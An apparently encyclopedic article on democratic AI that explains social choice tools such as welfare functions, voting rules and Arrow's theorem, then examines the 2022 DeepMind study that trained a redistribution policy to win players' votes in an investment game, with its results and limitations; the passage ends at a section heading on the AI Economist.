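# Democratic AI as a Formal Method for Aligning AI Systems with Their Users' Values

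## What a formal definition of democratic AI must specify

Democratic AI is an approach to building AI in which a stated rule computes a system's objective from its users' preferences. The rule may be a vote, an average of scores or some other procedure, as long as its makers write it down and users' answers can change the result. In the usual practice, called expert-only specification, designers fix the system's objective or rules without input from users. Democratic AI borrows its tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It has taken quite different forms. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), researchers trained a redistribution policy to win people's votes, while a 2023 definition lets users set the weights on qualities such as accuracy and fairness.

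Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) note in *Democratic AI is Possible* that people commonly use "democratising AI" to mean making AI open and accessible. They reserve "democratic AI" for systems whose development, alignment (fitting a system's behaviour to human values) and governance come under the influence or control of democratic processes. A system can have either property without the other, since anyone may be free to download a model whose goals one company chose, and voters could set the goals of a system that only one agency operates.

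### The general template

Suppose a system has $n$ users, and let $A$ be the set of options open to its designers, such as possible versions of the system. Let $u_i(a)$ be a number for how much user $i$ values option $a$. A function $W$ combines the $n$ numbers into one, and the democratic choice is the option with the highest combined score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; W\big(u_1(a), \dots, u_n(a)\big)$$

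Where users supply rankings and no numbers, a voting rule takes the place of $W$. The general name for any function that turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or score is an aggregation rule. Expert-only specification fits the same notation with the users removed:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; g(a)$$

Here $g$ is a score that the designers wrote. They may have meant it to benefit users, but no user's answer can change it.

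Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, base the comparison on how a finished system behaves. They write a system as $f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y$, where $X$ is an input such as a question, $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ has asked for, and $Y$ is the output. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and entry requirements, and each university wants to be featured prominently. The developer is not a stakeholder because it decides what $f$ is.

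A system that ignores everybody reduces to $f(X)$. Social choice theorists use the word "dictatorship" for a rule that always follows one particular voter, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest that ignoring all voters is a more extreme case. Such a system still passes a standard test of fairness called anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same when two people swap ballots, because it reads no ballots. Equal treatment is therefore too weak to mark out a democratic system. Unanimity further requires that the system not produce an output if every stakeholder prefers another available one. Bachmann and colleagues also propose a practical check, running the system with and without the stakeholders' input. If the stakeholders prefer the output that ignored them, the method of including them has failed.

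The training technique does not show which formula a developer has followed. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) makes this point about two common ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model to people's judgements of its answers, and constitutional AI adjusts it to a written list of principles. Either experts or the affected public could supply the judgements or the principles.

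### Five choices that every version makes

To apply the template, someone has to decide who counts as a user, what to ask them, which options are open, which aggregation rule to use, and how to search for the optimum. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must settle the choices of people, measurement and aggregation at the outset. They cannot leave these choices to a democratic process, because such a process needs an electorate and a rule before it can decide anything. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote through a vote among men. Baum concludes that the case for social choice is weaker than it looks, since designers cannot avoid building in their own ethical views. That seems right, but the two formulas are still not equivalent, because under the democratic one the users' answers affect the result even after the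 designers have made their choices.

Whose values count can matter a good deal. Baum considers a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving faster benefits them, but the extra energy use and pollution affect everyone else, who have no say. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed such a car. The same problem is harder to solve for children and future generations. Even after designers decide who counts, they can rarely consult everyone. They may draw a representative sample, or let people elect representatives, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

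Conitzer and colleagues want questions that people find natural, that yield information about their values, and that produce answers a training method can use. An open comment box does well on the first two requirements, but its answers are hard to use in training. Sorting a chatbot's replies alphabetically would be easy but would reveal nothing about people's values. Which attitude to measure is also a philosophical problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes what people instruct, what they intend, what their behaviour reveals, what they would want if informed and rational, what is in their interest, and what they value. These can differ, since behaviour may reveal an addiction, and people who have lived with deprivation may ask for little because they expect little.

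The options can be decision rules as well as single outcomes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) concerns the collective choice of such rules, for example one that a hospital system will apply repeatedly to allocate kidneys. For a language model, the options might be a handful of replies to one question, every possible reply, or probability distributions over replies. They might even be all possible settings of the network's internal parameters, though no voter could understand what those settings meant. In every case, the task limits which options are feasible, so a user's favourite may be something the system cannot produce.

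Officials can score every candidate in an ordinary election, so the search for the optimum has no real counterpart there. An AI system has far too many possible behaviours to score them all. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute as a pipeline. People judge a small sample of outputs, a model learns from those judgements to score unjudged outputs, and training then pushes the system towards high scores. Each stage can go wrong separately. Even if the learned score has every property desired of a voting rule, the resulting behaviour may lack those properties.

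### Utilities and social welfare functions

A preference is a comparison between options, such as a user preferring X to Y. A ranking puts all the options in order, so a user who places X above Y and Y above Z also places X above Z. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that representation theorems show a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality. They doubt that human values always obey these axioms, since a person may have no settled rate for trading one value against another. The formula above assumes that such rates exist.

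A social welfare function is an aggregation rule that gives each outcome one number computed from everyone's utilities. Three standard versions are

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i u_i(a), \qquad W_{\text{min}} = \min_i u_i(a), \qquad W_{\text{prod}} = \prod_i u_i(a)$$

The sum of users' utilities measures total benefit, while the minimum measures only the benefit to the worst-off user. The product is a compromise between them, since it depends on every user's utility but one very low utility greatly reduces it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the product in its formula for democratic alignment, with the stated aim of protecting minority viewpoints.

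Suppose five users must choose among versions X, Y and Z of a system. Three rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. The utilities below are invented to fit those rankings.

| Version | Utility for each of the three | Utility for each of the two | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 22 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

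The sum selects X, and the other two functions select Y. The sum also depends on the scale each person happens to use. If the three users express the same preferences in numbers one fifth as large (2, 0.8 and 0.2), the totals become 8 for X and 12.4 for Y, and the sum now selects Y. For reasons like this, Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. The change of scale does not affect which option the product selects, since every option's product shrinks by the same factor, but the product still depends on what each user treats as zero.

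### Majority rule and the Borda count

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by using only rankings. With two options, majority rule selects the one that more than half of the voters prefer. With more than two, a natural extension is to hold a majority vote on each pair. An option that beats every other option in these votes is called a Condorcet winner. In the example, X is the Condorcet winner because it beats both Y and Z by 3 to 2.

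The Borda count scores an option by how many others each voter places below it. With $m$ options, as Procaccia and Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, define it, a voter gives $m-k$ points to the option in $k$-th place, so here a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0:

- X: (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6
- Y: (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7
- Z: (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2

Y wins under Borda's method even though a majority prefers X to Y. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it collects in head-to-head contests. X collects 3 votes against Y and 3 against Z, for a total of 6, while Y collects 2 against X and 5 against Z, for a total of 7. Condorcet counted how many contests an option wins, whereas Borda counted the votes it receives in them. The two began this argument in eighteenth-century France, and theorists still disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's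 *Voting Methods*. Supporters of X can point out that most users rank it first, and supporters of Y that nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards broad acceptability, and they report the classic complaint that this favours bland options over distinctive ones.

The example also shows a weakness in the Borda count. Without Z on the ballot, X beats Y by 3 points to 2. Z could never win, since every user prefers Y to it, yet adding it makes Y the winner. Voting theorists call Y and Z "clones" because all five users rank them next to each other. Whoever draws up the list could therefore make Y win by adding a slightly worse copy of it. Conitzer and colleagues consider this a serious problem for chatbots, where near-identical replies are common.

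They also give a case with 23 voters in which three reputable rules crown three different winners:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count selects C. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, so it removes C and then selects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head, drops the narrowest majority that conflicts with the rest, and selects B. The voters' opinions are the same in each case, so a developer who reports only that "the users chose" an objective has left out the voting rule that determined the winner.

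The aggregation rule also affects whether people have a reason to report their opinions honestly. Suppose three people rate a reply from 0 to 10, and their true opinions are 3, 6 and 6. If the system takes the average, the result is 5, and the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median (the middle rating), the result is 6 whether that person reports 3 or 0. Rules that prevent this kind of manipulation are rare, and Conitzer and colleagues note that under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes benefit from casting a false ballot.

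### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner at all. The smallest case has three voters, who rank three options as follows:

1. A, B, C
2. B, C, A
3. C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, yet voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. In this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, each option loses to another by 2 to 1, so an instruction to "build what the majority prefers" cannot be followed. The Borda count gives a three-way tie at 3 points each.

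Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return a collective ranking, possibly with ties. (Arrow called these rules "social welfare functions", a wider sense than the numerical one above.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might ask such a rule to meet:

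- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always an ordering from better to worse, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. The name for this condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

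Arrow's theorem states that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails the second, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count fails the last, as removing Z showed. As a voting rule, expert-only specification is an ordering that no ballot can alter. It fails only the third condition, because it can place X above Y when every user prefers Y.

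How much this matters depends on which condition designers can give up. Some commentators have read the theorem as proof that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Conitzer and colleagues draw a milder lesson: relax independence and accept that the ranking of two options may depend partly on other options. Designers may also know that some combinations of preferences will never arise. If the options run along a line from cautious to permissive, and everyone prefers options nearer to their own favourite, an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle. Designers could also collect utilities instead of rankings, since the theorem covers only rules that use rankings, but they would then have to compare one person's numbers with another's, which Arrow refused to do. Needing only a single winner instead of a full ranking does not avoid the problem, because a similar theorem holds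 for that case.

### Aggregating preferences or endorsing principles

These results apply differently to two approaches that Gabriel distinguishes. In the "aggregationist" approach, a system collects people's ethical preferences and combines them in real time. In the "democratic" approach, people choose principles or goals for the system through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and the system then works under them. The template covers both, but the options are individual decisions in the first approach and whole sets of principles in the second.

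Gabriel finds the obstacles to continuous aggregation formidable. Preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want, individuals are often inconsistent, and maximising a total takes no account of how benefits are distributed. The impossibility theorems are a further obstacle. The democratic approach has the advantage of legitimacy, which no social welfare function measures. Principles that people have actively endorsed can bind them in a way that merely well-justified principles cannot, and this matters most for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale. The template also takes each $u_i$ as given, whereas people who discuss a proposal may change their minds before they vote.

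Endorsement by vote still needs a voting rule, and Gabriel concedes that the paradoxes may return here. Three factions choosing among three draft constitutions can form a majority cycle as easily as three voters choosing among three options. The hope is that debate will expose the weaknesses of some drafts and build support for others, though no theorem guarantees this or rules it out.

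## A redistribution policy trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked people to vote, without debate, on rules they had just played under. Nearly all of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their method, which they called "Democratic AI", used an online game in which four people pool money. They trained a neural network to share out the proceeds in whatever way would win the most votes from the players, then ran elections between the network's policy and several rivals.

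Economists call this kind of sharing rule a mechanism, meaning a rule that determines what each person receives based on what people do or report. A mechanism's designer normally begins by choosing an aim, such as revenue or total welfare. Koster and colleagues wanted to relieve AI researchers of that choice because researchers may be biased and may not resemble the wider population. In their system, the social value that training tries to raise is the number of votes won.

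### The investment game

Four people play together for ten rounds. In each round player $i$ receives an endowment of $e_i$ coins, privately decides how many of them, $c_i$, to pay into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of $r = 1.6$, and a mechanism then divides all of it among the four. Player $i$ receives a payout of $y_i$ and finishes the round with $e_i - c_i + y_i$ coins.

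One randomly chosen person in each group, the head player, receives 10 coins every round. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. These endowments stay fixed for the whole session. The most unequal groups have endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2). Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount, is 0.38. Koster and colleagues liken this to the level in present-day Russia.

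Each coin paid in makes the group as a whole 0.6 coins richer. Whether it makes the contributor richer depends on the mechanism. Let $C$ be the sum of all contributions, let $\rho_i = c_i / e_i$ be the fraction of their endowment that player $i$ gave, and let $P$ be the sum of the four fractions. Three well-known ideas about fair distribution then become three formulas:

$$y_i^{\text{strict egalitarian}} = \frac{rC}{4}, \qquad y_i^{\text{libertarian}} = r c_i, \qquad y_i^{\text{liberal egalitarian}} = rC \, \frac{\rho_i}{P}$$

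The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share, whatever they contributed. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player gave, on the principle that people are accountable for their choices but not for their starting position. A tail player who gives 2 coins out of 2 therefore receives twice as much as a head player who gives 5 out of 10.

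Suppose a group with endowments (10, 2, 2, 2) contributes (5, 2, 2, 2). These 11 coins grow to 17.6 in the fund. The players contributed 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 of their endowments, and these fractions add up to 3.5, so the head player's liberal egalitarian payout is 17.6 × 0.5 / 3.5, or about 2.5 coins.

| Rule | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout | Head player's final coins | Each tail player's final coins |
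|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Suppose the tail players keep giving everything and the head player cares only about money. Under the libertarian rule, the head player finishes with 10 coins after giving nothing and 16 after giving all 10. Under the strict egalitarian rule, giving nothing leaves the head player with 12.4 coins and giving everything leaves 6.4. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the figures are 10 and 6.4. Only the libertarian rule gives the head player a selfish reason to contribute. But under that rule the tail players finish with 3.2 coins each however much the head player gives, while under either of the other rules they would have 6.4 each if the head player gave everything.

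In Koster and colleagues' first experiment, 756 people played under the three rules, and their behaviour broadly followed this arithmetic. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players in unequal groups soon learned to contribute, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less under that rule when the others were poorer. A mechanism can thus become unpopular by letting contributions collapse or by producing very unequal results. It can also take so much from the richest player that they stop contributing.

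### A space containing all three rules

The most popular policy might be some mixture of the three, so the team defined a continuous space of rules with two parameters, $v$ and $w$:

$$y_i = v\, y_i^{\text{rel}} + (1 - v)\, y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}} = r\,[\,w c_i + (1-w)\, \bar{c}_{-i}\,], \qquad y_i^{\text{rel}} = r\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w \rho_i + (1-w)\, \bar{\rho}_{-i}\,]$$

Here $\bar{c}_{-i}$ and $\bar{\rho}_{-i}$ are averages over the other three players. The parameter $w$ determines how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution relative to the other players' contributions. The parameter $v$ determines whether the rule measures contributions in coins or as fractions of endowments. Setting $w = 1$ and $v = 0$ gives the libertarian rule, and $w = 1$ with $v = 1$ gives the liberal egalitarian one. Setting $w = 1/4$ makes all four contributions count equally towards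 every payout, which gives the strict egalitarian rule for any $v$. The four payouts always add up to the size of the fund.

Intermediate settings are compromises. With $w = 1$ and $v = 1/2$, halfway between libertarian and liberal egalitarian, the head player in the worked round would receive about 5.3 coins and each tail player about 4.1. Koster and colleagues call the whole space the "ideological manifold". They searched it for the strongest opponent for their network, which required far more elections than was practical with people.

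### Virtual players and their votes

The team solved the problem of cost by training with virtual players instead of people. These are neural networks trained to imitate how people play the game. A virtual player receives the endowments, latest contributions and latest payouts of all four players, and outputs a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. It also has a memory, so its behaviour can depend on earlier rounds. The training data came from pilot sessions with about 4,000 participants, and the team compared the virtual players' predictions with how 384 new people played.

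Virtual players also have to vote. In the pilot sessions, Koster and colleagues found, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, meaning the payout divided by the endowment. They built the voting model on this one quantity. Let $R_i^M$ be player $i$'s relative payout under mechanism $M$, added up over the rounds. The probability that player $i$ votes for mechanism A over mechanism B is then

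$$p_i(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(R_i^A - R_i^B)}}$$

with a slope of $s = 1.4$. If both mechanisms give the same relative payout, the probability is one half. If A leads by 1, it rises to about 80%.

This formula is the researchers' estimate of what people value, and it rests on some strong assumptions. A lead of 1 means 10 extra coins for a head player but only 2 for a tail player with an endowment of 2, so one coin has five times as much influence on the poorer player's vote. The formula also leaves out the coins that players kept. A head player who withholds everything under the liberal egalitarian rule finishes with more money than one who contributes, but has a relative payout of zero. During training, the network had no other information about how people would vote. The team found that a wide range of slopes led to similar policies, but changing the slope does not test whether relative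 payout was the right quantity.

A longer preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, contains better evidence on that point. The team tried to predict the votes in their later experiments from relative payout, absolute payout and the group's total contributions. Only relative payout reliably predicted votes in the contests with all four policies the researchers chose as opponents. Absolute payout also predicted votes in the contests with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, and the statistical evidence for it there was stronger than for relative payout. Adding measures of inequality or of other players' payouts made the predictions fit less well.

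Players also answered seven questions after voting. Their answer about which referee would leave them individually better off was by far the strongest predictor of their vote. Their views on which referee was fairer, and which would do more for the majority or for collaboration, also predicted it. The team concluded that voting was mostly self-interested. The voting model represents self-interest reasonably well but has no term for other motives.

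### Training against a rival

Koster and colleagues held a round-robin tournament among rules from the two-parameter space, with virtual players voting. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every other entrant, so it was a Condorcet winner among virtual voters, and there were no Condorcet cycles. Its margins over similar rules were small. In the preprint, it won 53.3% of votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6% against the halfway mixture. The team then used it as the rule their network had to beat.

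Each round, the network that sets the shares receives twelve numbers, made up of the endowment, contribution and fraction contributed for each of the four players. It outputs four positive shares that add up to 1. Its design guarantees that a player's seat number does not affect their share. The network has no memory, so it cannot reward or punish players for what they did in earlier rounds.

Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, written $\theta$, to raise the expected number of votes against the rival $B$:

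$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(\theta)\right], \qquad p_i(\theta) = \text{probability that player } i \text{ prefers } \theta \text{ to } B$$

This specifies most of the general template for democratic AI. An option $a$ is one setting of the network, $u_i(a)$ is the probability that player $i$ votes for it, and $W$ is the sum of these probabilities. Because each probability lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by using a larger scale. The objective counts votes, not elections won, so a fourth vote in a group that already favours the network adds as much as a deciding vote elsewhere.

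To improve $\theta$, the training method needs to know how a small change in the shares would affect $J$. Part of the effect is direct, since a larger share means a larger payout and a likelier vote. The rest works through behaviour, because payouts in one round influence what people contribute in the next. Virtual players contribute whole coins at random, so a tiny change in payout does not shift a contribution smoothly, though it does shift the probability of each contribution. Koster and colleagues combined the two effects in one expression:

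$$S = J + \bot(J) \times \sum_{i} \sum_{t=2}^{10} \log p\big(\bot(c_i^t)\big)$$

The symbol $\bot$ marks a quantity held constant in the calculation. The second term favours payouts that raise the probability of contributions made in games that won more votes than average. It starts at round 2 because no payout can affect contributions in the first round. The team made 10,000 of these updates and simulated 1,024 games for each, half under the network and half under the rival.

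They then tested the result on new groups of people, added the new data to the training set for the virtual players, and repeated the process. The final policy was the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM).

### The policy that training produced

Because the network has no memory, the team could draw its policy as a surface showing how the head player's share depends on the fractions that head and tail players give. The policy is broadly liberal egalitarian because it bases payouts on the fraction of their endowment that players give. It differs mainly in that players receive almost nothing from the fund unless they contribute roughly half of their endowment, whereas under the liberal egalitarian formula a small contribution always earns a small payout. The head player in the worked round, who gave 5 coins out of 10, was right at this threshold.

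Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing this kind of dilemma prefer mechanisms that punish free riders, who take from the fund while giving little to it. They describe the policy as mixing ideas from across the political spectrum, since it redistributes to those who started with less and penalises those who do not contribute. The threshold does not seem to depend on the opponent used in training, since Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) obtained a similar one in *HCMD-zero* without choosing an opponent.

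Drawing the policy as a surface also lets researchers describe it in words, which matters if people are to judge it. In the questionnaire, players rated it more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues admit that this is odd, since equal shares are simpler. But players never saw a description of either policy and had to work out both from their payouts. The researchers add that people might have reacted differently to a verbal explanation.

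### Elections against the three fixed rules

Participants came from two crowdsourcing platforms and lived in Britain or the United States. A session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten under "referee" A and ten under referee B. One referee was the trained policy and the other was a rival, and their order varied between groups. Everyone then voted for the referee they preferred and played four more rounds for money.

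The vote worked as a lottery. If three players chose A and one chose B, the group had a 75% chance of playing the last rounds under A and a 25% chance of playing them under B. Each vote added 25 percentage points to the chosen option's probability, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly. Koster and colleagues call these elections "majoritarian", but the term describes how they totalled votes across groups, since the minority's choice could still win within a group.

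| Rival | Votes for the trained policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

The four members of each group played the same games, so their votes are not independent. The team accounted for this in their statistical tests, and all three results held up. They report 2,508 participants in this second experiment, although the votes add up to 3,260. The most likely explanation is that the smaller figure omits the 776 people who played against the strict egalitarian rule, since including them makes the sizes of the first three experiments add up to the reported total of 4,776.

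The trained policy beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, its vote share depended heavily on endowments. It won 64.5% of votes when all four players had 10 coins each and 54.5% under moderate inequality, but only 47.4% in the two most unequal conditions, where tail players had 2 or 4 coins. Koster and colleagues treat the 47.4% as a tie, though the counts in the published chart give 48.8% (334 of 684 votes).

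The trained policy's overall vote share of 54.5% overstates how well it handled inequality. When everyone has the same endowment, giving a larger fraction is the same as giving more coins, so the liberal egalitarian formula reduces to the libertarian one. The policy's most decisive wins over the liberal egalitarian rule came from these games. Excluding the equal-endowment groups, the policy won 711 of the 1,372 votes shown in the chart, or 51.8%.

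The trained policy beat the libertarian rule among equals, although that rule already rewards every coin contributed. In *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review in PNAS, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues note that the policy paid generous contributors in equal groups more than their contributions would justify. They suggest that this helped people discover sooner that contributing pays. Five of the review's nine authors had worked on the 2022 study.

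In simulation, according to the preprint, the trained policy won between 51.0% and 51.9% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule in all five conditions. With human voters, its share ranged from nearly two thirds in groups with equal endowments to under half in the most unequal groups. The simulation correctly predicted a narrow overall win but underestimated how much endowments would affect the vote.

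### Rational players and human referees

Standard economic theory offers a cheaper substitute for virtual players, which is to assume that people simply maximise their own return. In the third experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a second network in the same way but with "rational" players, who needed no human data to decide what to contribute. The preprint describes these players with a variable $g_i$ called generosity:

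$$c_i^t = \frac{e_i}{1 + e^{-g_i^t}}, \qquad g_i^{t+1} = g_i^t + \alpha_i \, \frac{\partial}{\partial g_i^t}\big[\,y_i^t + e_i - c_i^t\,\big]$$

After each round, rational players adjust their generosity in the direction that would have earned them more if the others' contributions had stayed the same. Each player has their own learning rate $\alpha_i$. Rational players vote using the same formula as the virtual players, which the team derived from human data. The experiment therefore tested only whether training needs a realistic model of how people contribute, not of how they vote.

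Of 736 new participants, 421 (57.2%) preferred the policy trained on imitations of people to the one trained on rational players. In unequal groups, the rational-player policy gave most of the fund to the tail players and neglected the head player. This favoured three of the four voters, but real head players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up poorer. Where endowments were equal, the two policies performed about the same, and the policy trained on imitations received 47.9% of votes. Koster and colleagues infer that the rational model may describe people well when they start as equals, but that human data may be crucial when endowments are unequal.

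The fourth experiment compared the network with human referees. The team recruited 61 former players for the role and trained them for up to an hour. The referees took a quiz on the rules and practised on three full games with virtual players, learning after each game how many votes they had won. They then earned £2 for every vote from real players. All groups had endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), one of the conditions that had been most difficult for the network. The team recruited 244 people to play, and 62.4% of those who voted preferred the network's policy to the referees'.

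The network and the human referees got different results because they shared the money differently. Human referees were less willing to give a head player a very low payout, and they rewarded tail players too little for giving generously out of a small endowment. Speed does not explain the result, because the software delayed the network's decisions to imitate human reaction times, and on average they came about seven seconds later than the referees'.

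It is debatable whether this contest was fair. The referees had three full practice games and a shorter refresher, while the network trained on about five million simulated games. But the referees could consider a player's behaviour in earlier rounds, which the network could not, and Koster and colleagues point out that the referees had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. The network outperformed briefly trained amateurs in one condition, but the experiment did not test experienced mediators or referees who had a few days to experiment.

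### The tyranny of the majority

Training a system to maximise votes does not reward it for helping people whose votes it does not need. Koster and colleagues raise this objection themselves, under its traditional name, the "tyranny of the majority". They accept that Democratic AI, like other democratic methods, may tend to favour the many at the expense of the few, and they consider this especially serious because AI could make existing discrimination worse.

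They reply that the problem is less severe in their game because they chose endowments to resemble real income distributions. The disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in these distributions, so the minority at risk is the rich. They also suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, as many legal systems do. In the preprint, they mention constraints that would encourage fairness or protect particular groups, but they don't recommend these or claim that there is a straightforward solution.

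The published chart gives separate counts for head and tail players, which makes it possible to see who was outvoting whom. These are the votes for the trained policy in the most unequal groups, (10, 2, 2, 2):

| Rival | Tail players | Head players |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 74 of 111 (67%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| Libertarian | 85 of 105 (81%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 108 of 264 (41%) | 54 of 88 (61%) |
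| Trained on rational players | 56 of 111 (50%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |

Against the libertarian rule, the trained policy won much as the objection predicts, because a large majority of tail players outvoted head players who strongly disagreed. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, most head players preferred the trained policy and most tail players did not, so training for votes had produced a policy slightly too generous to the rich to win a majority. More surprisingly, when the alternative was a policy trained on rational players, which favoured the tail players, their votes split almost evenly, and the head players' votes decided the contest for the policy trained to win votes.

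The likely reason is that the head player in these groups holds 10 of the 16 coins and can refuse to contribute them. Any policy that treats this player too harshly shrinks the fund and loses votes among the tail players as well. The minority in this game is therefore protected by its wealth rather than the voting, and a poor minority would not have this protection.

In a group with endowments of (10, 10, 10, 2) where everyone contributes everything, the liberal egalitarian rule would give each player 12.8 coins. The libertarian rule would give the three richer players 16 each and the poorer one 3.2. Three of the four voters would do better under the libertarian rule, and the fourth has only 2 coins to withhold, so training for votes would push the network towards favouring the richer three. None of the elections included such a group, so the team's point about income distributions holds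 for their game but does not justify the method in general. Koster and colleagues come close to saying so in a summary for DeepMind's website, where they call for more work on how to trade off the preferences of majorities and minorities.

The proposed remedy would probably work in a case like this one. For example, a constraint could require that everyone who contributes fully finishes each round with at least some minimum. Somebody would then have to choose the minimum and decide which groups deserve protection, and the votes that train the network cannot determine either.

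### Government by AI, strategy and deliberation

Although the AI policy beat human referees in an election, Koster and colleagues explicitly reject "AI government", in which autonomous systems make policy without human intervention. They present Democratic AI as a research method for finding mechanisms that people might like. They argue that developing a policy is separate from implementing it, and that implementation should stay with elected human representatives. They also acknowledge that their players did not know which referee was a machine, and that some might have preferred a human referee had they known.

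On this view, an election among players is more like a product trial than a mandate. That makes the claim easier to defend, but much of the democratic decision-making would happen later, when representatives decide whether to adopt the network's policy. The experiments provide no evidence about that stage.

Tacchetti and colleagues return to these issues in their review and add the problem of strategic participants. A mechanism learned from data is not guaranteed to withstand people who try to exploit it. They think an artificial player could well be trained to disrupt a policy like the one from 2022, much as researchers can craft images that fool a computer vision system. The training process is also vulnerable, since people who know that their behaviour will shape the final policy may act differently to influence it. If head players in the pilot sessions had agreed to withhold their coins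 whenever payouts disappointed them, the virtual head players would have learned to do the same, and training would have favoured policies that paid them more. The lottery gave people no reason to cast a false vote, but it did not prevent this kind of manipulation.

Even honest participants are hard to imitate. The virtual players were trained on the play of people who had learned the game under other mechanisms and may behave differently under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because designing a good mechanism requires a good model of people, which in turn requires data from play under that mechanism. Repeating the cycle of testing and retraining reduces the problem. Imitation still cannot predict a sudden shift in what a whole group does, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had telephones.

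Their last criticism concerns the meaning of "democratic". The 2022 study recruited voters from a crowdsourcing platform and used simple majority rule, which they say risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. Selecting participants more carefully and using more sophisticated voting rules would help. But systems trained on votes alone achieve "only a limited version of democracy", because they leave out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Players in the investment game could see what the others gave and received, but a head player had no chance to explain why 10 coins should not count as a debt to the group, and tail players had no chance to answer. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people deliberate as well as vote.

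## How much of the goal researchers still choose

Players' votes set the goal in the 2022 investment-game study, but the researchers still picked the rival policy that the network had to beat. Researchers choose more of the goal in some related systems and less in others. All of these systems use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, so whoever defines the reward sets the policy's goal. In the AI Economist, a tax-setting system from the software company Salesforce, the designers wrote the reward themselves. A DeepMind team also wrote the reward in a 2025 study of a shared resource, although six of the ten authors had worked on the voting study. HCMD-zero, also from DeepMind, still uses votes but does not need researchers to choose a rival policy.

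### A tax planner with a goal written by its designers

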